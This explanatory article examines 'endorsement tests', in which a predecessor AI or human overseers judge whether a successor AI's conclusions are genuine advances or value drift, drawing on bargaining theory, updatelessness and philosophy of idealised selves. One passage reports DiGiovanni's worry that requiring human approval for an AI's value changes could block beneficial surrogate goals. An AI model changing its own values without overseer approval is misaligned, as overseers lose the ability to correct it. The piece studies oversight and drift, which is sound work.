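# Endorsement tests: asking a predecessor to judge a successor AI's conclusions

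## The problem an endorsement test is meant to solve

An endorsement test checks the conclusions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the successor, against the judgement of the system that came before it, the predecessor. The successor is more capable and has taken over the predecessor's task or decisions. The predecessor, the people who oversaw it, or both review the successor's reasoning and say whether they accept its conclusion. The idea is part of a discussion about hard, irreversible choices. A developer may want the wisest available system to make them, but may also fear that a later system no longer has the earlier one's goals. No AI laboratory has publicly described running such a test as a fixed procedure, and the literature consists of proposals, arguments and experiments on related tasks.

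### Why an early system might bind itself too soon

Bargaining is the clearest case of a choice that an AI system might make too early. An agent makes a commitment when it binds its own later choices, for instance to refuse any offer below a set share. Commitments can give an agent an advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers steer at each other, and the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who understand this advantage will hurry to bind themselves first, so that everyone else must adapt to them. He called this contest a commitment race.

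The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists in a narrow sense, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat is in place, yielding has better consequences. Between two such agents, the one that commits first can largely dictate terms. "First" here depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it chooses, not on clock time, so an agent that studies its counterpart for longer may weaken its own position. As Kokotajlo describes it, the agents would collectively gain from learning more before they commit, but each gains individually from committing early, when it knows less.

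The worst outcomes come when each side commits without knowing what the other has done. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about bargaining for a little while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (two formulas from economics that can divide the same gains differently). Years later they meet and end up at war. DiGiovanni gives a simpler example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can lower its own.

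People make rash threats too, but Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect worse from software. A program can alter its own code to commit itself to a ruinous promise, while a person needs unusual resolve to keep one. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and less restrained by concern for their reputation. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, roughly the policy of acting as one would have chosen to before learning one's own situation, he resolved to follow it from then on. He is now glad that he had no way to make that resolution binding.

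It is still unclear how serious the problem is, and Kokotajlo himself was not certain that it was a big one. A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence), argued that an agent can escape the pressure by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within a week, the post carried a notice that this argument might have a fatal flaw. It still claimed, more modestly, that if the two sides' commitments overlap only a little, the proposed scheme might keep the overlap from growing into a disaster.

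### An example: dividing 100 units

Suppose two parties must divide 100 units, and the fair share is 50 each. The proposer offers a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Economists call this the ultimatum game.

The predecessor is the responder, and it knows two policies. It can accept any offer, but a proposer who foresees this will offer it almost nothing. Or it can refuse every unfair offer, which removes the temptation to cheat but lets a small, sincere disagreement about fairness destroy the whole sum. If one side believes that 50 out of 100 is fair and the other believes that 49.9 is, they lose all 100. A predecessor in a commitment race would feel pressure to bind itself to one of these policies immediately.

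The successor instead recommends accepting an offer of 40 with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making the unfair offer. The proposer would keep 60 if the responder accepted, and a fair offer would have brought it 50 for certain, so the probability of acceptance must stay under 50/60, or about 83%. At 80%, the proposer expects 0.8 × 60 = 48 units, which is less than 50, and the responder expects 0.8 × 40 = 32.

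| What happens | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 50, responder accepts | 50 | 50 |
| Proposer offers 40, responder accepts every offer | 60 | 40 |
| Proposer offers 40, responder refuses every unfair offer | 0 | 0 |
| Proposer offers 40, responder accepts with probability 80% | 48 | 32 |

The same rule covers other offers. If the proposer offers *q* units, with *q* below 50, the responder accepts with a probability under 50/(100 − *q*). That limit is about 71% for an offer of 30 and about 56% for an offer of 10, so even a very unfair offer can succeed more than half the time. A calculating proposer still has no reason to offer less than 50. A proposer who sincerely thinks that 40 is fair will usually get a deal. If the responder accepts that offer 80% of the time, it expects 32 units, whereas a blanket refusal would have brought it nothing, but one such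 meeting in five still leaves both sides with nothing.

The policy comes from *Ultimatum Game* (2016) by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which uses a sum of $10. It suggests accepting an offer of *q* dollars below the fair $5 with probability (5/(10 − *q*)) raised to the power 1.01. Because the exponent is slightly above one, the proposer's expected gain falls slightly as the offer gets worse. The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32.

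Yudkowsky (2013) proposed an earlier version of the idea, without randomness, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under his rule, an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would have done under the fair one. His example was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which steady cooperation brings each player 12 points and steady defection brings each 8. An agent should turn down a deal that gives it 9 and the other player 14, because accepting would reward the other player for skewing its idea of fairness. It may accept a deal of 10 and 11, because the other player then gets less than the 12 it could have had. This rule needs an intermediate deal, which the ultimatum game lacks because an offer can only be accepted or rejected. Randomised acceptance creates one, since at 80% acceptance the expected payoffs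 are 32 and 48, both below the fair 50. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formalised the 2013 idea and generalised it to games with several players, each with its own set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

None of this proves that the policy is right. Yudkowsky presents the probabilistic rule as an informal suggestion and says that nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles. The rule takes a fair share as given, and it deters only a proposer who can foresee how the responder will act. Experimental results that he cites partly support it. People accepted $5 out of $10 in 96% of cases and $4 in 79%, so a proposer could expect $4.80 from the fair offer and $4.74 from the slightly unfair one. But they rejected $3 much more often than his rule would, and people who scored high on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time, so a proposer facing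 them could expect more from the unfair offer ($5.52) than from the fair one ($4.95). The example resembles awkward real cases because a reviewer can check the arithmetic in a minute, but careful people could still disagree about whether an agent should bind itself to the policy.

### Why leave the choice to a successor

A predecessor that commits today can choose only among the policies it has thought of. If it leaves the decision open, a successor with more knowledge and more time to reflect may find a policy like the randomised one. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, stress that an early system may be unaware of relevant possibilities, which is worse than being unsure about them. They study agents that re-evaluate a commitment when they become aware of new possibilities. Waiting is also risky, because a rival may commit in the meantime, but a badly chosen commitment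 may last as long as the system that made it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects human supervision of every decision to become uncompetitive and then infeasible (*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, February 2026). People would then have to rely on AI systems for strategy and for building the next generation of systems, including work so open-ended and philosophical that nobody can check the output effectively. Redwood Research wants these systems to be wise, which includes having sound judgement where feedback is poor or absent. It hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which first systems that are aligned and wise enough make their successors more so, and small faults shrink with each generation. It thinks something like this basin is real but concedes that nobody knows how it works in detail or how hard it is to reach. The argument does not rule out faults growing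 if the first systems start outside the basin.

An endorsement test is meant to distinguish two kinds of disagreement between a successor and its predecessor that look the same from outside. The successor may have made an advance, meaning a conclusion that is better by the predecessor's own deeper standards, though the predecessor did not reach it. Or it may have undergone value drift, a change in what it aims at that the predecessor would not accept as an improvement even if it fully understood the change. Suppose a predecessor was inclined to accept any offer, and its successor now turns down 40 units one time in five, leaving both sides with nothing. The successor may have worked out that occasional refusals deter low offers, or some accident of training may have made it inclined to punish people. An observer who sees only the refusals cannot tell which. The predecessor's surprise doesn't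 settle the question either, because an advance would surprise it as much as drift would.

### What goes into the test and what comes out

We can learn more from the successor's reasons. If its conclusion really is better by the predecessor's own standards, there should be an argument that starts from things the predecessor already accepts and ends at the conclusion. If the successor's values have drifted, the argument should contain a step that the predecessor would not accept. In an endorsement test, a reviewer tries to find out which is the case by checking each step.

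The test has three inputs: a conclusion, the reasoning for it, and a reviewer. The conclusion must be specific enough to accept or refuse, such as "when offered 40, accept with probability 80%" rather than "trust my judgement about bargaining". The reasoning includes any calculations and evidence the successor relies on. The choice of reviewer can change the result, because the same argument may convince a team of human overseers but confuse the predecessor, or the reverse. Conclusions also differ in distance, which is how much explanation and learning a reviewer would need before it could accept them.

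The reviewer can accept, refuse, or return no verdict. It refuses when it understands the argument well enough to find a step it rejects. It returns no verdict when it cannot follow the argument, runs out of time, or finds that the argument depends entirely on a premise it cannot assess. If a developer records "no verdict" as a refusal, readers of the record cannot tell a bad argument from a difficult one.

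Judging a conclusion differs from judging the system that reached it. Redwood Research wants developers to test an AI system's alignment and capabilities before anyone defers to it. A system that passed would then make many decisions that nobody reviews one by one, whereas an endorsement covers a single conclusion. The arithmetic in the 100-unit example is correct even if a successor with bad aims presents it, and a successor with excellent aims can still make a multiplication error.

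DiGiovanni discusses surrogate goals, in which an agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that anyone making threats will target the new goal. An inspector who compared the successor's goals with the predecessor's would find a difference and might raise the alarm, but a reviewer who read the reasons for the change might approve it as a way to protect what the predecessor already cared about. DiGiovanni worries that a developer trying to prevent misalignment might forbid the AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed the humans, no one would be left to approve the surrogate goal, and the AI could not adopt it.

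### The two errors

A reviewer can wrongly accept a conclusion that comes from error, drift or manipulation (a false endorsement) or reject one that is an advance (a false rejection).

Both errors can easily occur in the 100-unit example. Suppose the successor mistakenly recommends accepting the offer of 40 with probability 90%. The proposer now expects 54 units, more than a fair offer would bring it, so the policy encourages the offers it was supposed to discourage. A reviewer who likes the general idea and skips the multiplication will endorse it. Now suppose the successor recommends the correct 80%, but the reviewer notices that this policy gives up 40 units one time in five. The reviewer rejects it, and a sound improvement is lost. The size of the loss depends on which policy the predecessor falls back on. If it returns to accepting any offer, it will get very little from a calculating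 proposer. If it returns to refusing every unfair offer, it will do as well as before against such a proposer, and will lose only when it meets someone who honestly disagrees about what is fair.

If a reviewer's ability stays the same, making it stricter reduces false endorsements but increases false rejections, and making it more lenient does the opposite. At the extremes, a reviewer that accepts everything is no better than letting the successor decide alone, while one that rejects everything leaves the predecessor's present opinions in force permanently, which deferring to a successor was supposed to avoid. To reduce both kinds of error, a developer needs a reviewer that is better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

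Present systems may not be good at this. DiGiovanni's anecdotal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when researchers give them a good deal of background. These improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) adds that the group has begun to evaluate whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. A model that reasons poorly about them might bind itself too early if left to decide alone, and it would also be worse at reviewing a successor that had found something better.

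## Which version of the predecessor has to agree

A developer who wants a predecessor's agreement must decide which version of the predecessor to ask. The developer could ask the predecessor before it hears the successor's argument, after it hears the argument, or after it has studied the relevant subjects at length. Or the developer could aim for the verdict of an idealised predecessor, one with more knowledge, time and reasoning ability. No one can question this idealised version, so its verdict has to be predicted. The same choice arises when the reviewers are human overseers.

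### How far a conclusion lies from the reviewer

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a scale of distance that helps to compare these options. The essay argues that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In its simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this kind of inference extrapolation. The distance of a result depends on how firm the steps of the inference are and how much explanation the person would need.

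Yudkowsky's scale of distance starts at "ground zero", the decision the person actually makes. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, his present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible, and would be blank rather than annoyed or outraged.

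Yudkowsky was writing about people, but the scale fits AI predecessors too.

| Version of the predecessor | What the developer has to do | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | Put the question to a preserved copy | Ground zero |
| After hearing the case | Give the copy the successor's argument | Short distance |
| After long education | Teach the copy, then ask it | Medium distance |
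| Idealised | Predict the verdict of a system that does not exist | Long distance, if the prediction is right |

The 100-unit example is mostly at short distance, because a predecessor that understands probability only has to check the arithmetic. The same conclusion would be at medium distance for a predecessor that had never encountered the idea of an expected payoff, since it would need some lessons first.

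Other parts of the successor's recommendation may be harder for the predecessor to endorse. The policy treats 50 units as the fair share. If one party had contributed more to the sum, or needed it more, the predecessor might have to study rival theories of bargaining before it accepted any split, and it might still find none of them obvious. The successor might also recommend binding itself to the policy when dealing with agents unlike any the predecessor has encountered. The arithmetic would be just as easy, but the predecessor might not know how to judge the commitment.

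### Before and after hearing the case

A developer can consult the predecessor as it stands by running the preserved copy on the same problem and comparing its answer with the successor's. The comparison is easy to run, and the developer can repeat it with different wording to see whether the answer is stable. But a conclusion can pass only if the predecessor would have reached it anyway. In the 100-unit example, a successor that recommends accepting 80% of the time will fail, because the predecessor has only its two simpler policies to choose from. A successor whose values have drifted will also fail if the drift changes its answer. The comparison will miss any error that both systems share. It is useful mainly for finding the conclusions that need a proper review.

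For the second version, the developer gives the copy the successor's reasons and lets it ask questions. Advances at short distance, which the copy readily accepts once it hears the reasons, can now pass. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes any further than this, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too eager to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He also thinks the helper should accept the friend's decision if the friend hears the argument and still disagrees.

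Hearing the argument helps only if the reviewer considers it. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred orders it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish at that point and shooting Fred. A reviewer that dismisses an argument unread is no better informed than if it had never received the argument. Even a reviewer that considers the argument may not understand it in one sitting if the argument relies on unfamiliar ideas. In that case the reviewer should return no verdict, and the developer has to decide whether to teach it those ideas.

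### After a long education

Educating the predecessor means giving it texts, exercises and objections until it can assess the argument for itself. The developer can do this within a single long session, which leaves the system unchanged, or by further training, which produces a new system. Further training can cause the drift the test is meant to detect, so the developer would have to keep an untouched copy for comparison. Reading within a session may also change a system's stated preferences, but the developer can discard the session and start again.

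Advances at medium distance can pass at this stage, and these are probably the ones a developer most hopes to get from a wiser successor. But the verdict may depend on the education. Yudkowsky gives the example of asking what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Even a crash course would take years, during which Fred's life could unfold in many ways. The resulting Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". He uses "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.

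The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more troubling example in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she may think of it as brainwashing. Afterwards, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Does a proper education include the novel? Carlsmith also points out that two students who read the same books in a different order might end up with very different values.

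A developer could educate several copies of the predecessor, using different teachers and reading lists, and count a conclusion as endorsed only if nearly all of them accept it. If the copies disagree, their verdicts probably depend more on what they were taught than on the argument. The developer could also show the original predecessor the syllabus before the teaching begins and ask whether it would trust a copy of itself that had completed the course. Neither precaution would help if every reasonable syllabus contained the same distorting text.

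### Predicting a fully informed self

When a conclusion is far from what the predecessor already understands, nobody can teach it enough to judge, so the developer has to estimate what the predecessor would think if it understood everything relevant. Moral philosophers have studied a similar problem for decades. According to full-information theories, something is good for a person if she would want it for herself when fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that a person's good should be linked to what moves her, and that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones.

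In Peter Railton's version, something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my actual situation, would want me to want it. The informed self acts as an adviser. If I already knew how a detective story ended, I might not want to read it, but I could still advise my ignorant self to read it. Likewise, an idealised predecessor should judge what the successor ought to do in its actual circumstances, including its limits and rivals, not what the idealised predecessor would do in its own position.

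Murphy (1999) observes that defenders of such theories all agree on a strong information requirement but still debate the exact ideal conditions. Some philosophers think the project fails altogether. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examined the ideal of a bird's-eye view over one's possible lives. A woman choosing between a religious and a secular life would have to take in both her point of view as a religious person and her points of view in various secular lives.

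*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin 1995), a review of Rosati's article, describes her two main objections. The first is that a person may not care what her informed self wants. A woman might habitually hurt her friends by pointing out their faults. To understand the harm fully, her informed self would need to empathise with the friends. If the woman lacks empathy, the wishes of an empathetic adviser may not matter to her. The second objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different kind of character from appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser able to appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

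Norlin thought Rosati had shown that trying to imagine the adviser leads to vexing problems, but not that the adviser is impossible. He also pointed out that her objections apply to theories on which full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. This more modest ideal would suit an endorsement test better. A developer can teach a predecessor as much as it can absorb and watch how its verdicts change, which gives at least some evidence about where they would end up. The developer has no such evidence about an omniscient predecessor, and if Rosati's second objection is right, there may be no fact about what that predecessor would say.

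### Whether the ordinary self would care

Rosati also proposed a condition that any theory of a person's good should meet, and it closely resembles an endorsement test. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) describes its two parts. First, the person under ideal conditions, considering her actual self's situation as someone about to occupy it, would want her actual self to make the choice. Second, the person in ordinary good conditions cares about what she would want under ideal ones. Ordinary good conditions exclude states such as being asleep, drunk, delusional or clinically depressed. The condition is meant to avoid what Railton called "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

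The second part requires only that the ordinary self care about the adviser's opinion, so that she would have some motive to follow the advice if she learned of it. She doesn't have to see why the choice is good. An AI predecessor could also agree in either of these ways. If it can follow the successor's argument, a developer can ask whether it accepts the conclusion. If it can't, the developer can describe how the successor was trained and how it reached its conclusion, and ask whether the predecessor cares what such a reasoner thinks. That answer would come from a system that exists and is running normally. It would still be weaker than an endorsement of the conclusion itself, because Rosati's ideal self judges under conditions that theorists stipulate to be authoritative, whereas a real successor may be mistaken.

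Hawkins rejects Rosati's condition, partly because people disagree about which ideal conditions deserve authority. She imagines Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil, and Martha, an artist with recurrent depression. Each would probably accept some description of a better-informed self as authoritative, but they might choose different descriptions, and both could be wrong about the conditions under which a person reliably judges her own good. Many people also give authority to judgements made with poor information or poor reasoning. A team of human overseers could likewise disagree about whose advice they would accept, and a predecessor could defer to a badly chosen adviser.

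Martha's case also shows that understanding need not lead to agreement. Medication would end her depressions and allow her healthy relationships and other achievements, but it would slightly alter her personality and make her art worse. Hawkins supposes that the medicated life would be the best one for her. Martha might know exactly what that life would contain and still not be drawn to it, because she cannot identify with the person she would become. Hawkins does not take this as a reason to deny that the medicated life is better for her. Her refusal would count for more in an endorsement test, which judges a successor by standards the predecessor already holds, though some philosophers would deny that an earlier self should have such a veto.

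### Idealisations that disagree

The developer still has to choose how to idealise the predecessor. Carlsmith considers three ways of picking the right procedure and finds problems with each.

One way to choose the version is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks, such as giving everyone full information. Carlsmith doubts that this would settle much. A fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he imagines it showing him its ideal world, which is full of tiny mirror-like machines running computations he cannot understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether this being has seen something precious or has lost touch with everything he cares about. Several such beings, built from him in different ways, might also want different worlds.

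Another way is to use the procedure that the person already favours. But people often feel torn about how to improve their own thinking, and some favour procedures that would lock in their beliefs before they had learned very much. The third way is to ask which procedure the person would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular because idealising her already requires a procedure. A procedure could produce a person who approves of it, but Carlsmith thinks that this is far too easy to achieve. Somebody who brainwashed a person into wanting only paperclips could also make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. A predicted predecessor's approval of the way it was idealised is therefore poor evidence that the idealisation was sound. It would be more informative if the predecessor approved of the procedure before being idealised.

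Idealisations that disagree about a lot may still agree on some things. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Yudkowsky similarly wanted distance and spread in an extrapolation to weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than a warning against it. If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, he thought this might not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

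Predicting what an idealised predecessor would decide is therefore more useful for stopping a plan than for approving one. If nearly every plausible idealised version would reject the successor's conclusion, a developer has good reason to hold back, whether it treats that rejection as authoritative or only as evidence. The developer learns little if one version would approve but the others' judgments can't be predicted.

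Carlsmith answers that nobody can leave the whole decision to a hypothetical self. He often imagines a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time with unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is and cannot modify itself. He trusts it partly because its abilities are so modest. He becomes less confident in its values as he imagines it building civilisations and growing stranger, and at some point he would simply have to choose whether to defer to it.

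### Revising what would have been best at the outset

An agent can also defer to its own earlier standpoint, as an updateless agent does when it follows the policy that would have been best at the outset. But the agent may have chosen its policy without thinking of something important. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to respond when it finds out. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps the plan its earlier self chose. An open-minded agent works out what it should have believed at the outset, given the possibilities it now knows about, and switches to the best policy still available on those beliefs. It therefore defers to its earlier self as that self would have been if it had known about those possibilities.

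Their main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her perfectly. If Alice's policy is to always drive straight, the other driver foresees this and swerves, and Alice gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when challenged, the other driver keeps going and she gets −1. A crash would give her −10. At the outset, the policy of always driving straight looks best.

Then Alice sees the other car keep coming, which she had thought impossible. She realizes that the driver may be a "crazy" type who never swerves. If *p* is the probability she should have given to this type at the start, driving straight was worth −10*p* and swerving was worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 10%. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal chances, driving straight was worth −5, and the revision is easy to justify.

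Opponents can exploit open-mindedness. A normal driver who foresees Alice's change of mind can keep going to make her consider that the driver might be crazy. She then swerves and gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal by the agent's revised beliefs and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the optimal version, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) later defended open-minded updatelessness and applied it to AI alignment (UDT stands for updateless decision theory).

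DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, describes a closed-minded mistake in the ultimatum game. Alice has never thought of Yudkowsky's randomised policy and fears a costly conflict with Bob, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. With 100 units to divide, a calculating Bob could offer her 21 and keep 79. Alice would have preferred the randomised policy if she had known about it. Under it, she would accept an offer of 21 with a probability just under 50/79, or about 63%, so Bob would do better to offer her 50. An open-minded Alice could switch to this policy when she learned of it, but a closed-minded Alice would keep her original commitment.

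### How an AI could lock itself into Bayesianism

The original form of open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its plans when it discovers new hypotheses. DiGiovanni reads it as also covering changes in the agent's principles for setting priors, which are the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it considers the evidence. Macé and colleagues left open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well. DiGiovanni goes further and would allow any refinement that a "maximally wise" variant of the agent would endorse, a suggestion he credits to Jesse Clifton. He calls this "really open-minded updatelessness". The agent's commitments then depend on what an idealised predecessor would endorse, and therefore on how the agent defines "maximally wise".

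DiGiovanni shows how an AI could get this wrong. At the outset, the AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted. To make the commitment usable, it specifies that this version has the AI's current range of hypotheses, principles for setting priors and ontology (its account of what kinds of things exist). Later, after thinking further about how to form beliefs, the AI stops fully endorsing Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are probabilities which change with evidence according to a fixed rule, and no longer thinks in terms of priors. But it is still committed to following the wise version's judgement, which relies on the old principles for setting priors, so it has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism.

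Making the adviser more intelligent would not solve the problem. Suppose the predecessor in the 100-unit example had defined a wise version of itself as one that chooses perfectly between accepting every offer and refusing every unfair one. However well that version reasoned, it would never recommend accepting 40 with a probability of 80%. DiGiovanni's example holds even if Bayesianism is correct. In that case the AI has been lucky, because its commitment would have bound it just as firmly to a mistaken view.

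A vaguer definition would avoid the trap but might give the AI no guidance. In a short dialogue by DiGiovanni, two copies of a highly capable, aligned AI try to decide how to deal with distant superintelligences. They keep asking each other to justify their principles, and eventually agree to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and idealise those views. Then one asks what "idealise" means, and they are stuck again. DiGiovanni accepts that it may be impossible to spell out all of one's philosophical standards in advance. He asks what minimal specification would be good enough to lock in, and how anyone could tell.

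Before the AI bound itself, a reviewer might have caught the mistake about Bayesianism by asking what would happen if the AI changed its mind about priors. That objection takes little reflection to find. It would be much harder to notice that a definition ruled out an idea nobody had thought of yet.

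## What a predecessor's agreement shows about the successor

Once the chosen version of the predecessor accepts the successor's conclusion, the developer still needs to know how much more confident in that conclusion it should be. Philosophers have studied the reverse question of when an earlier self should trust a later one. If such trust were always reasonable, a predecessor could adopt its successor's conclusions as soon as it heard them, and nobody would need a test.

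### The reflection principle

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that he called Reflection. It is about credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = *r*) = *r*

Here Cr₀ is a person's credence now, Cr₁ is her credence at a later time, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". If she supposes that she will later be 80% confident of rain, on that supposition she should be 80% confident now. If she doesn't know what she will think, her present credence should be the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is equally likely to end up 90% or 30% confident that a bridge is safe should be 60% confident today.

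Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends the idea with the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the forecast overnight. Someone studies his procedures and finds that, whatever data come in, the morning forecast will be below 20%. The evening forecast is defective, because the forecaster's own method already implies that it is too high. Van Fraassen draws from this the fairly weak general principle that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have.

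Van Fraassen's 1984 argument relied on betting. To explain that kind of argument, he describes a boy, Pierino, who today values one block as much as three marbles but knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. Pierino is willing to sell three marbles for one block now and to buy them back for nine blocks next year. He then has the same marbles as before and eight fewer blocks. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss, and a person who violates Reflection seems open to one.

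The betting argument is now in doubt, and van Fraassen himself stopped relying on it. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that it needs dubious assumptions about the agent's infallibility. Without them, an agent can violate Reflection and still avoid a sure loss if its credences obey the laws of probability and it updates them on evidence by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. Briggs concludes that the Dutch book for Reflection reveals only self-doubt, a suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. Similarly, a predecessor that doubts its successor need not be irrational.

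Spohn (2023) adds a backward-looking counterpart to the reflection principle. An endorsement test is also backward-looking, but it requires the earlier system to examine an argument, whereas the reflection principles only relate one credence to another.

### When not to trust a later self

Ulysses knows that his ship will pass the sirens. He believes that steering toward the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, while he hears the sirens' song, that doing so would lead to peace and happiness. Reflection implies that he should believe this now. Instead he has himself tied to the mast, and most readers think him wise. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she will take LSQ should not become 99% confident today that she can fly.

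A later self can also go wrong by forgetting. In an example by William Talbott, a woman eating spaghetti for dinner knows that she will eventually forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Her later credence that she ate it tonight will therefore be 10%, but she should not adopt that credence now, because she can see what she is eating. Likewise, a successor may reason flawlessly from what it knows but lack a fact that the predecessor had.

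Van Fraassen defends Reflection against such cases with a dilemma. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and who learns that he will have this deficiency for the next five years. If the scientist can still control how he forms opinions, he should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons, which leaves him no reason to expect an irrational change. If the effect is too strong to resist, what he will have in five years is not really an opinion of his, so Reflection doesn't apply to it, just as it wouldn't apply to a coma. This defence is harder to use for AI systems. A predecessor usually has no control over how developers train its successor, so it can't promise to guard the successor's judgement the way a person can promise to guard his own. The predecessor would also have to work out whether the successor's conclusion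 was a considered opinion or the result of an influence it couldn't resist, which is the original problem.

Briggs prefers to give the principle an escape clause. A person must obey Reflection if she is certain that her later credence will come from conditionalizing on true evidence. Almost nobody can be certain of that, so Briggs also provides a rule for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

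Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*

*D* is the expected error, the amount by which the person expects *r* to exceed the credence her later evidence would support. For LSQ, *D* is 0.99 minus her present credence that she can fly. Subtracting *D* from 0.99 gives her present credence, so she learns nothing from the fact that she will feel confident. If her later self is reliable, *D* is close to zero and the rule is nearly the same as Reflection.

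Most interesting cases lie between these extremes. Suppose Persi, a persuasive magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed, and you will be completely convinced by whatever he says. You are 90% sure he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. Your later credence in heads will be 1, with an expected error of 0.05, so your credence in heads now, supposing that you will be convinced of heads, should be 0.95.

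Briggs then supposes that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, though you will be too charmed to take this into account. The overall figure is still 0.95. But a listener who took his speed into account could be certain of heads after a slow report and only 50% confident after a fast one. A reviewer in an endorsement test should be like this listener. It is less knowledgeable than the successor about many things, but it may notice a sign of error that the successor has ignored.

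Further training resembles an example that Briggs invented. An agnostic is considering a university where all the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs, and he expects that studying there would make him 90% confident that God exists. If he thinks the university would corrupt his judgement, his expected future belief shouldn't move him. If he thinks it would teach him to recognise a kind of evidence he has been missing, he should take that future belief seriously now. He may also expect a mixture of both. His prediction alone doesn't tell him which description is right, so he would have to find out how the university changes people's minds.

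Even a reliable successor may be unsure of its own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such an expert modest and show that Reflection fails for it. Suppose you know who the expert is, but the expert is only 70% sure that it is the expert. If you adopted all of its opinions, you would be only 70% sure too, which contradicts what you know. A popular fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. But this allows you to defer to someone whose actual opinions are reliably wrong, such as someone who always gives the true one of two possibilities a probability of 20%, which is less accurate than giving each 50%.

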